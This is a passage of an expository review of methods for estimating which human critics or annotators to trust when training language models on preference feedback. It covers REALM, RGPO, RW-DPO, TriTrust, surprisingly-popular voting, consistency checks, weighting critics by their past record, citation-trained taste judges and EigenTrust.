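*REALM* applies the idea to labels, such as whether a comment is a personal attack, instead of preference comparisons. It treats each label as a mixture of the language model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × (model's probability of that label) + (1 − β)/K,

where K is the number of possible labels and β lies between 0 and 1. With two labels this is the same as Crowd-BT with q = (1 + β)/2. Since β can't be negative, q never falls below one half, so the learner can ignore an annotator but never reverse one.

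The main tests used four datasets labeled by real annotators. On the three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, *REALM* beat every alternative, scoring an average of 2.9 percentage points above the best one. With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model classified 92.4% of Wikipedia comments correctly using *REALM* and 84.7% using ordinary fine-tuning. With several labels per comment, *REALM* scored 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for a model trained on answers from Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for one trained on majority votes.

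These figures probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary workforce, because the researchers built the training data using only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels. Telling critics apart helps a developer only when they differ in reliability. On a fourth dataset, of emotions in Reddit comments, the annotators were trained and about equally good, and all the methods scored almost the same.

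*REALM* also beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 tests with simulated annotators, by five points on average. The most striking result came from two-choice questions about everyday physics, where one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so most of the training labels were wrong. The largest model scored 76% with *REALM* and 26% with ordinary fine-tuning. The votes alone can't explain this, because treating the two bad annotators as reliable would have fitted more of the labels. The language model could probably answer many of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, which provided independent evidence that the good annotator was reliable. This would help less where the model's initial preferences are themselves in question.

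The estimates were less accurate in this two-choice task than in tasks with more options. *REALM* gave the good annotator a reliability of only 0.28, although it still ranked her first. With two options, as in preference comparisons, a random guess is right half the time, so guessing is harder to distinguish from skill.

### Judgements of helpfulness

Huang and colleagues work with feedback closer to the kind that developers use to train chatbots. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs Dawid and Skene's loop on human judgements of which answer is more helpful and discards the pairs that the loop classifies as ties. It then trains the language model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method, giving more weight to pairs on which the reliable critics agree. An evenly divided pair that isn't discarded still gets half the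 full weight.

One of the two datasets, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs judged by 227 people, some of them experts in the relevant subject. The baseline used the same training but counted every critic equally. Using RGPO with DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on the harder Arena-Hard test. The results varied widely with the training method. A Qwen model's AlpacaEval score rose from 73.1% to 80.1% with SimPO, a variant of DPO, but its Arena-Hard score fell by about one point with DPO. In both tests, a language model judged the answers and people didn't check them.

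Estimating reliability accounted for most of the gain. The Llama model scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval when the team removed that step and kept the extra weighting, and 37.5% when they kept the estimates and removed the weighting. But estimating reliability also raised the share of pairs classified as ties from 12% to 29%, and the model did not train on ties. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping difficult pairs, whichever critics had judged them. Huang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which annotators had reported low confidence, which helped less. A closer test would be to drop an equal number of pairs, chosen only because the critics disagreed on them.

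In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs, so the method may have had too little evidence to score them. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each judgement. Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the record instead, which gave six stand-in annotators, each of which may combine judgements from several people. RGPO improved the Llama model's AlpacaEval score there too, from 28.8% to 31.8% with DPO. The positions differed in their typical reliability scores, but these results can't show that the method found particular people who judge well.

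### Doubting one vote at a time

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) estimate the reliability of each vote without modelling the critics. Their method, RW-DPO, uses the same reversed-vote formula as Crowd-BT, but with a separate weight w for each vote. When w is 1, the vote counts as cast; at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the vote clearly conflicts with the language model's preference.

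The researchers tested the method by reversing 10% to 30% of the labels in a set of comparisons and using it to fine-tune a language model on them. The model's win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and it did better than a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. The second result suggests that the method also benefited from discounting some of the original labels, which may have been mistakes or sincere preferences that were harder for the model to fit.

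Luo and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably tell a genuine vote from a reversed one using a single vote on a close pair. If a label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the difference in scores, even when the true scores are known. That is 27% when the scores differ by one point and 5% when they differ by three. To find every reversed label among 10,000, the learner would need pairs whose scores differ by about nine points or more. A genuine critic would choose the lower-scoring output in such a pair about once in 10,000 comparisons, and nobody needs advice on pairs that far apart. Recording who cast each vote helps because the learner can then combine weak evidence from many votes by the same critic.

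### Error or taste?

Most of this evidence concerns mistakes about something with a right answer. The table sets out what each method was correcting.

| Method | Who gave the feedback | What counted as right | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriTrust | Simulated critics | A programmed reward | Random or backward votes |
| BoRaEM | Real workers, then added spammers | Actual age or standard reading level | Factual and careless error |
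| REALM | Real and simulated annotators | Reference labels or quiz answers | Mostly factual and careless error |
| RGPO | Real annotators | No independent answer | Error and preference mixed together |
| RW-DPO | Preference labels, some reversed by researchers | The labels before reversal | Artificial error |

A few of REALM's datasets involve matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is toxic. But the tests scored annotators against one reference label, so "reliable" there means close to the reference. Only RGPO's experiments used real people's preferences between open-ended answers, and those preferences were about helpfulness, not literary quality. None of these experiments shows that a learner can identify critics with better taste.

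RGPO's treatment of ties shows why it is difficult to move from modeling critics' errors to modeling their tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that much disagreement comes from taste, but a method that assumes one true preference per pair cannot represent two groups who want different things. It may call the pair a tie and drop it, or adopt one group's preference and mark the other group as less reliable. In a collection of literary comparisons, the dropped pairs would probably include many on which trained writers and other readers choose different texts. A developer who wanted the model to learn what the writers notice would need those pairs most.

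## Can it find good critics when they are in the minority?

A learner that estimates critics' reliability from their votes can identify a minority of good critics if everyone else votes more or less at random. If the others share a consistent preference of their own, the learner will usually rate the good critics as unreliable, and more votes from the same people won't correct the error.

### Two explanations of the same votes

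Votes can't fix the direction of the scores, because the minus signs cancel when both scores and the critic's β change sign:

σ((−β) × ((−r(A)) − (−r(B)))) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

In the invented example, ninety general judges each prefer poem A with probability 0.6, and ten experts each prefer it with probability 0.15. Two explanations predict exactly the same votes. In the first, A scores a point higher than B, with a β of 0.41 for the general judges and −1.73 for the experts, so the experts usually prefer the worse poem. In the second, B scores a point higher, with a β of −0.41 for the general judges and 1.73 for the experts, so the experts are excellent judges and the general judges do slightly worse than chance.

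Collecting more votes can't show which of the two explanations is right, because both make any set of votes equally probable. It will only give a better estimate of how far apart the poems are and how firmly each critic votes. In TriTrust, Hosseini and colleagues' method, which explanation the system learns depends on where training starts.

### Three against one, and one against three

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on 500 invented items instead of robots. They described each item with random numbers and used a hidden rule to give it a true score. Four simulated critics each judged 256 pairs, drawn from separate sets of items. Each critic could be reliable, random or opposed to the hidden rule. The team ran each mixture of critics 200 times and counted a run as correct if the correlation between the learned and true scores was above 0.5.

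| Critics | Correct when all scores start at zero | Correct when scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one opposed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

TriTrust normally uses a stabilised start in which all scores are zero, and this lets the majority set the direction. With one reliable critic and three opposed to it, TriTrust learned the ranking backwards and gave the reliable critic a negative β. When the test was repeated, it found the right ranking in one run out of 200.

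The large random start's higher success rate with a lone good critic, 62.5%, is misleading because the learner adopted the lone critic's ranking in about six in ten runs, whether that critic was right or wrong. The learner has no access to the true scores, so it cannot distinguish three reliable critics and one opposed critic from one reliable critic and three opposed ones. A run that adopts the majority's ranking is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. The two success rates should therefore add up to about 100%, and they add up to 98.5%.

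Hosseini and colleagues explain that large random scores favour some ranking before anyone has voted, and critics who happen to agree with it gain trust. That alone would produce the right ranking in about half of runs, but the method did so in 18%. The published settings suggest another cause. Each critic's trust starts at only 0.01, and the learner lowers it when the random scores fail to predict that critic's votes. A drop of slightly more than 0.01 makes everyone's trust negative, and the learner then fits scores that reverse most of the votes. Small random scores did little harm. When reliable critics outnumbered opposed ones, the method succeeded in at least 92% of runs if the typical gap between two items' random scores was 0.5 or less, but in no more than 34.5% if the gap was 1.4.

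The team then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, opposed and random critics in a group of ten, running each 100 times. Starting from zero, the method found the right ranking in about 99% of runs when reliable critics outnumbered opposed ones. It did little better than chance when the two groups were equal in size, and learned the reverse ranking when opposed critics outnumbered reliable ones. Random critics made little difference, although a large number of them could make the result less clear when the other two groups were nearly equal.

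### A random crowd and a crowd with its own taste

The reliable-majority condition therefore requires only that good critics outnumber opposed critics, not that they be a majority of all critics. In Hosseini and colleagues' walking task, two reliable critics and three random ones taught the robot to walk well, but only after 3,000 to 5,000 comparisons. Replacing one random critic with an opposed one helped at first, raising the reward after 500 comparisons from 263 to 533, because the learner could reverse the opposed critic's votes.

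A small group with a strong preference can outweigh a larger group with a weak one. In the example of the two poems, the ninety general judges give A an expected 9 votes more than an even split would, while the ten experts give it 3.5 fewer, so A scores higher. If the general judges had no preference, the experts would decide which poem scored higher, and they would still do so as long as each general judge preferred A with a probability below about 0.539.

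The experts would still need enough comparisons for their preference to prevail. If the ninety vote at random, chance will put A ahead on roughly one such pair in four, but over 25 similar pairs it would almost never outweigh the experts' preference. If the ninety share a consistent preference, it doesn't average out, and the learner follows it more confidently as data accumulates.

The critics in the sweep of 66 mixtures all had equally strong preferences or none, so counting them was enough. With real readers, the strength of each group's preference should matter as well as its size. The experiment with 28 writers and 516 general readers allows a rough calculation, though not a test. When AI models worked from a prompt alone, the experts' choices on quality were about 23 percentage points from an even split, in favour of the human passages. General readers' choices were about 7 points from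 an even split, in favour of the AI passages. One expert would then balance about three general readers, so the pool as a whole would favour the human passages if experts made up more than about a quarter of it.

On style, the experts' preferences were about 21 points from an even split, while the general readers' were less than one point from it. One expert would therefore offset nearly thirty general readers, or about eight at the upper end of the confidence interval. This means the same experts could be outvoted on quality but prevail on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, so this conflict disappeared.

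These calculations treat each judgement as a choice between human and AI writing, whereas a real reward model would learn about many qualities at once. The near-even split among general readers could come from carelessness or from differing tastes that cancel out. A learner with a single scale of quality would treat the split as noise in either case, and would then favour the experts only because they are more consistent.

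The learner may ignore an expert who only partly disagrees with the public. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a critic who reversed half of her judgements at random, her β settled near zero. A poet who shares the public's taste in sonnets but has the opposite taste in free verse could get a similar β if she judges equal numbers of each, and the learner would then ignore her even though she never votes at random.

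### Asking critics to predict the vote

If votes can't settle the direction, a developer can ask critics both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes this method and selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

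One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but a few know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that two-thirds of people vote yes when the correct answer is no, and that 20 out of 21 would vote yes if the correct answer were yes. People know both figures but are unsure which situation they are in. A yes voter who is two-thirds sure of her answer predicts a yes vote of

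2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.86.

A no voter who is five-sixths sure of his answer predicts that 71% of voters will vote yes. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% vote yes, so the rule selects no.

Confidence couldn't have replaced the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct a second case, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, with the same votes and the same confidence on each side. This time the correct answer is yes. If it were no, only one person in six would vote yes, so the average prediction for the yes vote is about 0.42, and the actual share of two-thirds is much higher than predicted. A rule based only on votes and confidence would give both questions the same answer, so it would get one of them wrong. This resembles the problem of the two poems, except that we can now use an extra question to tell the explanations apart.

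The method also worked with real people, making 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. For the art questions, 20 gallery professionals and 20 graduate students without art training judged whether each of 90 works was worth more than $30,000. Both groups guessed too low, and pooling their votes made this worse. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional was right about 30% of the time, but the majority of professionals was right only about 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected the bias by accepting that a work was worth more than $30,000 when about a quarter of the group voted that it was.

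Prelec and colleagues suggest that panels could use the method to judge artistic merit, but their art study tested judgements of market price, which is a fact. Participants also gave each work a thumbs up or down and predicted how many others would like it, but the paper doesn't use those answers.

On questions of taste, the rule can favour a minority for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose ninety readers prefer poem A and expect 95% of people to agree, while ten prefer poem B and, knowing their taste is unusual, expect 90% to prefer A. The average prediction for A is 94.5%, but only 90% of readers prefer it, so B is surprisingly popular. This happens whether the ten are trained poets or people who like any poem about trains. The rule can also work against experts. If readers overestimate how many people admire difficult poems, the easy poem will be surprisingly popular.

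The method makes more sense for taste when the minority knows a fact that would change the majority's mind. For example, the ten readers may recognise that poem A copies a better-known poem, and most of the ninety would change their vote if they knew. Similarly, in the question about Pennsylvania, the minority knows that Harrisburg is the capital. If the ten just have different taste, no fact would change the majority's mind, and the rule only shows that the majority underestimated how many people disagree.

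People could also manipulate the result by predicting dishonestly low support for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues recommend discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system Prelec introduced in 2004. It rewards accurate predictions and gives each answer a score equal to the logarithm of its actual share of the vote divided by its predicted share. In the example with ninety and ten readers, those who chose B would get log(0.10/0.055), or about 0.60, and those who chose A would get about −0.05. In theory, people maximise their total score by answering honestly. This gives critics a reason to report their real taste, but it doesn't show which taste is better.

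Developers often ask raters to rank several outputs, which complicates the predictions. Four outputs have 24 possible orders, and few people could estimate how many voters would choose each order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) adapts the method by asking people to predict only the group's top choice or a single ranking.

### Checking whether critics repeat themselves

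Developers can also show critics the same pair twice. If a critic chooses the better output with probability q each time, and the two judgements are independent, the chance of the same answer both times is

q² + (1 − q)².

This is 0.82 for a critic who is right 90% of the time and 0.50 for one who is right half the time. It is also 0.82 for a critic who is right only 10% of the time. The test therefore estimates the size of β but not its sign.

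Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several checks of this kind, including repeating a question later, rewording it or changing the order of the options. These can catch judgements with little basis. In one of their datasets, the same person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, a rater gave one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 and a similar request, worded differently, a score of 0. Such inconsistencies also appeared among raters who had passed attention checks. Personal characteristics explained very little of the variation between raters, so a developer couldn't have screened out the inconsistent ones by background.

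The consistency checks miss critics who consistently judge by the wrong standard. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who understand "helpful" differently, some as informative, some as emotionally supportive and some as easy to act on. Each rater can still answer consistently. Someone who always picks the longer story would also pass, but a careful reader might fail because she noticed more on the second reading and changed her answer.

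Consistency checks can help a small group of good critics by removing random votes that would otherwise take thousands of comparisons to average out. They don't help against a majority that consistently prefers something else. They can also change which opinions count. In Ghafouri and colleagues' harm data, more consistent raters tended to rate prompts as more harmful (a correlation of 0.65). The team leaves open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

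### Sorting critics into groups

Instead of assuming that everyone follows or opposes one standard, a developer can let the learner look for several groups with different tastes. Each group g has its own scores r(g), and an unknown critic belongs to it with probability π(g). The chance that this critic prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Σ π(g) σ(r(g, A) − r(g, B)),

where the sum runs over the groups. The learner estimates the scores, the size of each group and the group to which each critic probably belongs, using only the votes.

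Suppose ten pairs each contain a clear poem and a strange one. Members of a large group choose the strange poem 40% of the time, while members of a small group choose it 85% of the time. A new critic chooses it in eight pairs out of ten. Those votes favour the small group by a factor of

(0.85/0.40)⁸ × (0.15/0.60)² = 26.

If one critic in ten belongs to the small group, this critic's odds of belonging to it were 1 to 9 before any votes and are now about 2.9 to 1, a probability of 0.74. A few dozen votes from each critic would usually be enough to tell which group they belong to, but one vote each would not be, even with a million critics.

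This model keeps the experts' preferences instead of treating them as noise or reversing them. The two groups can also agree on some things, such as disliking gibberish, and a negative β can't represent that agreement. Hosseini and colleagues mention two related systems for teaching simulated agents. PrefMoE learns several sets of rewards and mixes them according to the behaviour it is scoring. Crowd-PrefRL combines many users' votes on each pair and can identify minority viewpoints.

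But swapping the names of the groups leaves every predicted vote unchanged. The learner can infer that 90% of critics have one taste and 10% another, but the votes don't show which group should train the model. The smager group might be poets, people who skim, or people who always click on the left. If the developer chooses the larger group, experts in the minority are still overruled. Choosing the smaller group requires some other reason to trust it. Grouping the critics does make the decision easier, because someone can read the poems each group likes best instead of investigating every critic.

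### Values, errors and behaviour

The same ambiguity arises whenever an observer tries to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward, meaning what she wants, and a planner, meaning how she turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her mistakes and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. So even an observer who could predict everything a person would do couldn't rule out any account of what she wants.

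The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. They also show that reversing both the reward (what she wants) and the planner (how she acts on it) produces the same behaviour and makes the program hardly any longer. A poet who often picks strange poems may be good at recognising merit in them, but she could equally want clear poems and reliably pick the wrong ones.

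Nobody would take the second account of the poet seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer an explanation. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is roughly sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

One objection is that the same argument would imply that physicists can't make progress, yet they do. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and someone could also invent absurd pairs of these, such as a law that lists everything that happens. The paper's claim that sensible explanations of people are more complex than absurd ones is also a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Preferring simpler explanations might therefore rule out more of the absurd ones than the paper suggests.

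This objection doesn't remove the problem of the reversed pair. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes predicting people from working out what they want in order to satisfy it. A developer who only wanted to forecast votes could use either explanation of the two poems. But if the developer trains a language model on the scores, one explanation teaches it to write like A and the other to write like B.

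Another reply is that assumptions are necessary, but modest ones may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the result is no reason for despair. They describe one method as promising, which starts by treating a person as nearly rational and then adjusts to fit her systematic mistakes. TriTrust's stabilised start similarly gives every critic the same positive trust, which assumes that most of them are roughly right. That assumption is reasonable for raters checking arithmetic but false in the artist's hard case.

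Knowing what kind of mistake someone makes can reveal more about what she wants. *Human irrationality (2021)* gives the example of a person who could risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she values more. Similarly, if a developer knows that a rater tends to favour long stories, the rater's choice of a much shorter one is strong evidence that she thought it was better. But the developer has to know about the bias first, because the rater's votes alone could equally mean that she sincerely values length.

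A little outside knowledge would be enough to settle the sign in the example of the two poems. If the developer knew that one of the experts was a good judge, that expert's β would have to be positive, so B would score higher and the other nine experts would also be reliable. Knowing that B was the better poem would have the same effect. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of such anchors to future work.

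## What outside evidence can show that a critic deserves trust?

A few questions with known answers can show whether a critic is usually right or usually wrong, which thousands of votes cannot. Suppose the critic is right either 90% or 10% of the time, and the developer considers both equally likely. Each correct answer to one of these questions multiplies the odds in the critic's favour by nine, so three in a row raise them from even to 729 to 1. This fixes the sign of the critic's β, and therefore the direction of the scores.

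Measuring the size of β takes longer. A developer needs about a hundred questions to tell a critic who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses, because the gap in their accuracy is then twice the standard error.

Few questions about a poem have answers in this sense. A developer could scramble the lines of a sonnet and ask which version is the original, or ask whether a summary gets a story's plot right. Such questions catch critics who aren't reading, but a critic can answer them all correctly and still be a poor judge of two competent poems. Developers most need advice on questions where informed people disagree, and those questions make poor tests because they have no agreed answer.

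Developers can instead compare a critic's judgments with those of people they already trust. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly on whether they agreed with the researchers. Critics who pass such a test share the researchers' views, including any mistaken ones. Hume's test, which uses old masterpieces, draws on the judgment of many more people, but a critic who recognises a line of Milton can praise it because she knows its reputation.

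### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

Test questions also don't suit feedback from a chatbot's users, who choose their own prompts. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking the two answers from different models, one of which is better overall. Nobody has to know which answer is better for a particular prompt. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more than half the time, while a careless one will pick it about half the time.

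Let μ be the fraction of comparisons that the stronger model would win if everyone paid attention. Let a be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The user then picks the stronger model with probability

1/2 + a(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, the estimate of a is (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.74 − 0.5), or 0.5. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.29, so the user could plausibly be almost entirely careless or fully attentive. If the gap between the models is wider, with a μ of 0.98, the standard error for the same user falls to about 0.13.

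The votes alone can't separate a from μ. A user who picks one model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or mostly careless with a μ of 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that the developer knows μ and that it is the same for all users. They suggest estimating it from outside evidence, a few tens of comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. An error in μ rescales every user's estimated attentiveness by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of users who have cast equally many votes, as long as the developer is right about which model is better.

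Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using an existing reward model to decide how an attentive user would vote. They then fine-tuned a language model on the votes of the 80% who seemed most attentive. When the two answers came from models with 7 billion and half a billion parameters, this filtering raised the fine-tuned model's win rate against the original from 58% to 64%. When the same model wrote both answers, filtering left the win rate at 59%. Selecting users by their true attentiveness would have given 67%.

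The simulated users were either paying attention or clicking at random, but real users differ in other ways. A user who always prefers longer answers will look attentive if the stronger model writes longer ones. Because the parameter *a* cannot be negative, a user who sincerely likes the weaker model's odd phrasing will look careless.

For fiction, people may also dispute which side of a comparison is stronger. Suppose a developer had assumed that the MFA writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment wrote better than AI. The expert judges preferred the MFA writers' work before the AI was fine-tuned and the AI's work afterwards, so they would have looked attentive at first and careless later.

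### The critic's past record

Some judgements can be checked later. A learner can give every critic the same weight at the start and reduce it after each outcome by the rule

w ← w · exp(−η · loss),

where the loss runs from 0 for a perfect judgement to 1 for the worst possible one, and η sets how quickly the weights change. This is one of a family of methods called multiplicative weights. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, interpret the weight as a critic's credibility in light of past performance. They compare it to the way the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave more weight to pollsters with better records.

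Suppose η is 0.5 and two critics have total losses of 2 and 5. Their weights are exp(−1), or 0.37, and exp(−2.5), or 0.08. The better critic has about 4.5 times the other's weight, and 82% of the total if there are only two critics.

The method guarantees a limit on regret, which is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the single critic that turns out best. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) give a limit of order √(T ln K) for T outcomes and K critics, if the developer chooses η well. Quadrupling the number of outcomes doubles this limit, so the limit on average regret per judgement halves. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to cause trouble.

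It also doesn't depend on the reliable-majority condition. Suppose one critic in a hundred averages a loss of 0.2 per judgement and the other 99 average 0.5. The first critic starts with 1% of the weight. If η is 0.5, she has half the weight after about 31 outcomes, however strongly the others agree.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) applies a similar rule to language models. Raters state how likely each answer is to be the better one. The developer releases the model, observes which answers customers prefer, and cuts each rater's weight according to the squared error of their estimates. Hao and Duan prove that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, when all raters keep equal weight, but only with √T under their rule. Their simulations used randomly generated opinions and customer preferences, so they don't show whether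 real raters can predict what customers will like.

Hao and Duan's best rater is the one who best predicts the customers. Another developer could choose a different outcome, and that choice can reverse the weights. Suppose critics X and Y have total losses of 2 and 5 when the outcome is a book's sales, but 5 and 2 when it is prizes. With η at 0.5, X ends up with 4.5 times Y's weight when the outcome is sales, and the ratio reverses when it is prizes.

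Sales figures arrive within months, but they also reflect the advertising, the price and the cover. They suit a developer who wants to predict sales. Prizes depend less directly on the market, but a handful of jurors award them, so scoring a critic against prizes mostly measures how well she agrees with another small group of critics. Lasting regard, Hume's test, takes decades to establish, and the learner could wait that long to score a critic's judgements. A critic who reviews one book a month would also need over two and a half years to make 31 judgements.

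Some outcomes are never observed, such as how an unpublished novel would have done. A critic who rejects anything unusual could therefore keep a good record, because most of their mistakes would be about books that are never published.

### Citations as the outcome

In science, citations, the references later papers make to an earlier one, are a faster and more plentiful outcome. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model to judge research ideas. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact.

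The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them in physics, drawn from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. The two papers in a pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time. The less cited paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other and no more than 70% of its total.

The judge model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. Reinforcement learning rewards it for each correct choice. The tests presented every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after this training.

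| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers left out of training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The trained model's lead of about one point is too small to be sure of with 1,000 pairs, but its improvement over its starting point is large. The training also raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after the base model's release, which the base model couldn't have read during its original training. The conference test was relatively easy, because it used only submissions with very high or very low scores, and the median gap within a pair was 6.1 points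 on a ten-point scale.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge merely recognised famous researchers or popular topics. One test paired papers linked to the same computer scientist, and another paired papers on similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across two model sizes.

A 4-billion-parameter version of the judge then provided the reward for training an idea generator, which proposes several follow-up ideas from a paper's title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. Three other language models then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. They chose the trained generator's idea for 81.5% of papers from the training period and 83.0% of later papers.

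Much of that improvement didn't come from the citation data. When Tong and colleagues used a judge with no citation training, the generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of these comparisons, so citation training added 8.5 and 12.5 points. The evaluators and the judge also both predicted which idea would have more citations, so the generator may have learned to write abstracts that language models find promising. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas to see if they worked.

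### Peer verdict or popularity?

Tong and colleagues present citations as a community's verdict, and refer to Hume on the joint verdict of qualified judges. Most people who cite a physics paper are physicists themselves, and they often cite it because they used it, so a citation is better evidence than an upvote from a passing reader. The judge's success with review scores also suggests that it learned something reviewers value.

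But scientists also cite papers to criticise them, or because everyone else in the field does. The judge predicted online attention nearly as well as it predicted review scores, and Tong and colleagues say that the attention score doesn't measure quality. In one of their examples, the judge's reasoning includes publication date and "citation momentum" along with the likely usefulness of the work, which are sensible factors for forecasting popularity. The test with similar topics makes it less likely that the judge relies on broad fashions, but it can't show that the more cited paper is better science. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers have few citations for years.

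Citation counts also weight every citing paper equally, so the training data are pooled feedback from peers. The judge learns what a field will take up, but not which scientists have good judgement. To identify those scientists, a developer would have to collect individual scientists' predictions about new papers and score them against later citations.

Even then, one outcome may not suit scientists who want different things. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to compare proposals. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. It starts with general preferences learned from the verdicts of language models that had access to the proposals' later results, then adjusts them to each researcher using 15 comparisons. Two of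 the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. Scoring both against citations would have made one of them look wrong, even if each had chosen the work they would rather do.

Adapting to individuals helped only slightly in this test. The general preferences scored 0.680 at predicting the researchers' choices, and the adapted version scored 0.693, on a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more. Each researcher supplied only ten test pairs, so the gap of 0.013 amounts to roughly one pair in the whole study. The starting point mattered more. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' judge instead, the adapted system scored 0.644.

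In a larger trial, 20 researchers from several fields explored proposals ranked either by the adapted system or by a language model that had only read their past choices. When the rankings disagreed and a researcher engaged more with one proposal than the other, the adapted system had suggested that proposal 68% of the time. This is evidence that the system found ideas these researchers wanted to pursue, but nobody has tested whether those ideas lead to better science.

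### Trust passed from person to person

A developer who can't score critics against outcomes may still know one or two people worth trusting, and can ask them whom they trust. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced in 2003 for file-sharing networks, extends this idea to a whole network. Each member divides their trust among the others, and the opinions of trusted members count for more. A fixed fraction of all trust always returns to starting members chosen in advance. If that fraction is 20%, member j's trust is

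t(j) = 0.8 × Σ t(i) c(i, j) + 0.2 × s(j),

where c(i, j) is the fraction of i's trust that goes to j, and s(j) is j's share of the starting trust. The algorithm applies this formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a developer chooses Ann as the only starting member. Ann gives 75% of her trust to Ben and 25% to Cal. Ben gives all of his to Ann, and Cal gives all of his to Ben. Their trust scores settle at 51% for Ann, 39% for Ben and 10% for Cal.

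Suppose that Ben and Cal agree to trust only each other. Ann still gives her trust to them, but she gets back only the fixed 20%. Ben ends up with 42%, Cal with 38% and Ann with 20%, although neither man's judgement has changed. Without the fixed fraction, Ben and Cal would hold all the trust.

A clique needs only a little trust from outside to do this. If everyone outside gives it a fraction f of their trust and its members trust only one another, its total share is

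0.8f / (0.2 + 0.8f).

When f is one tenth, the clique gets 29% of all trust. Returning more trust to the starting members limits the clique's share, but it also makes the method more like a jury the developer picked by hand.

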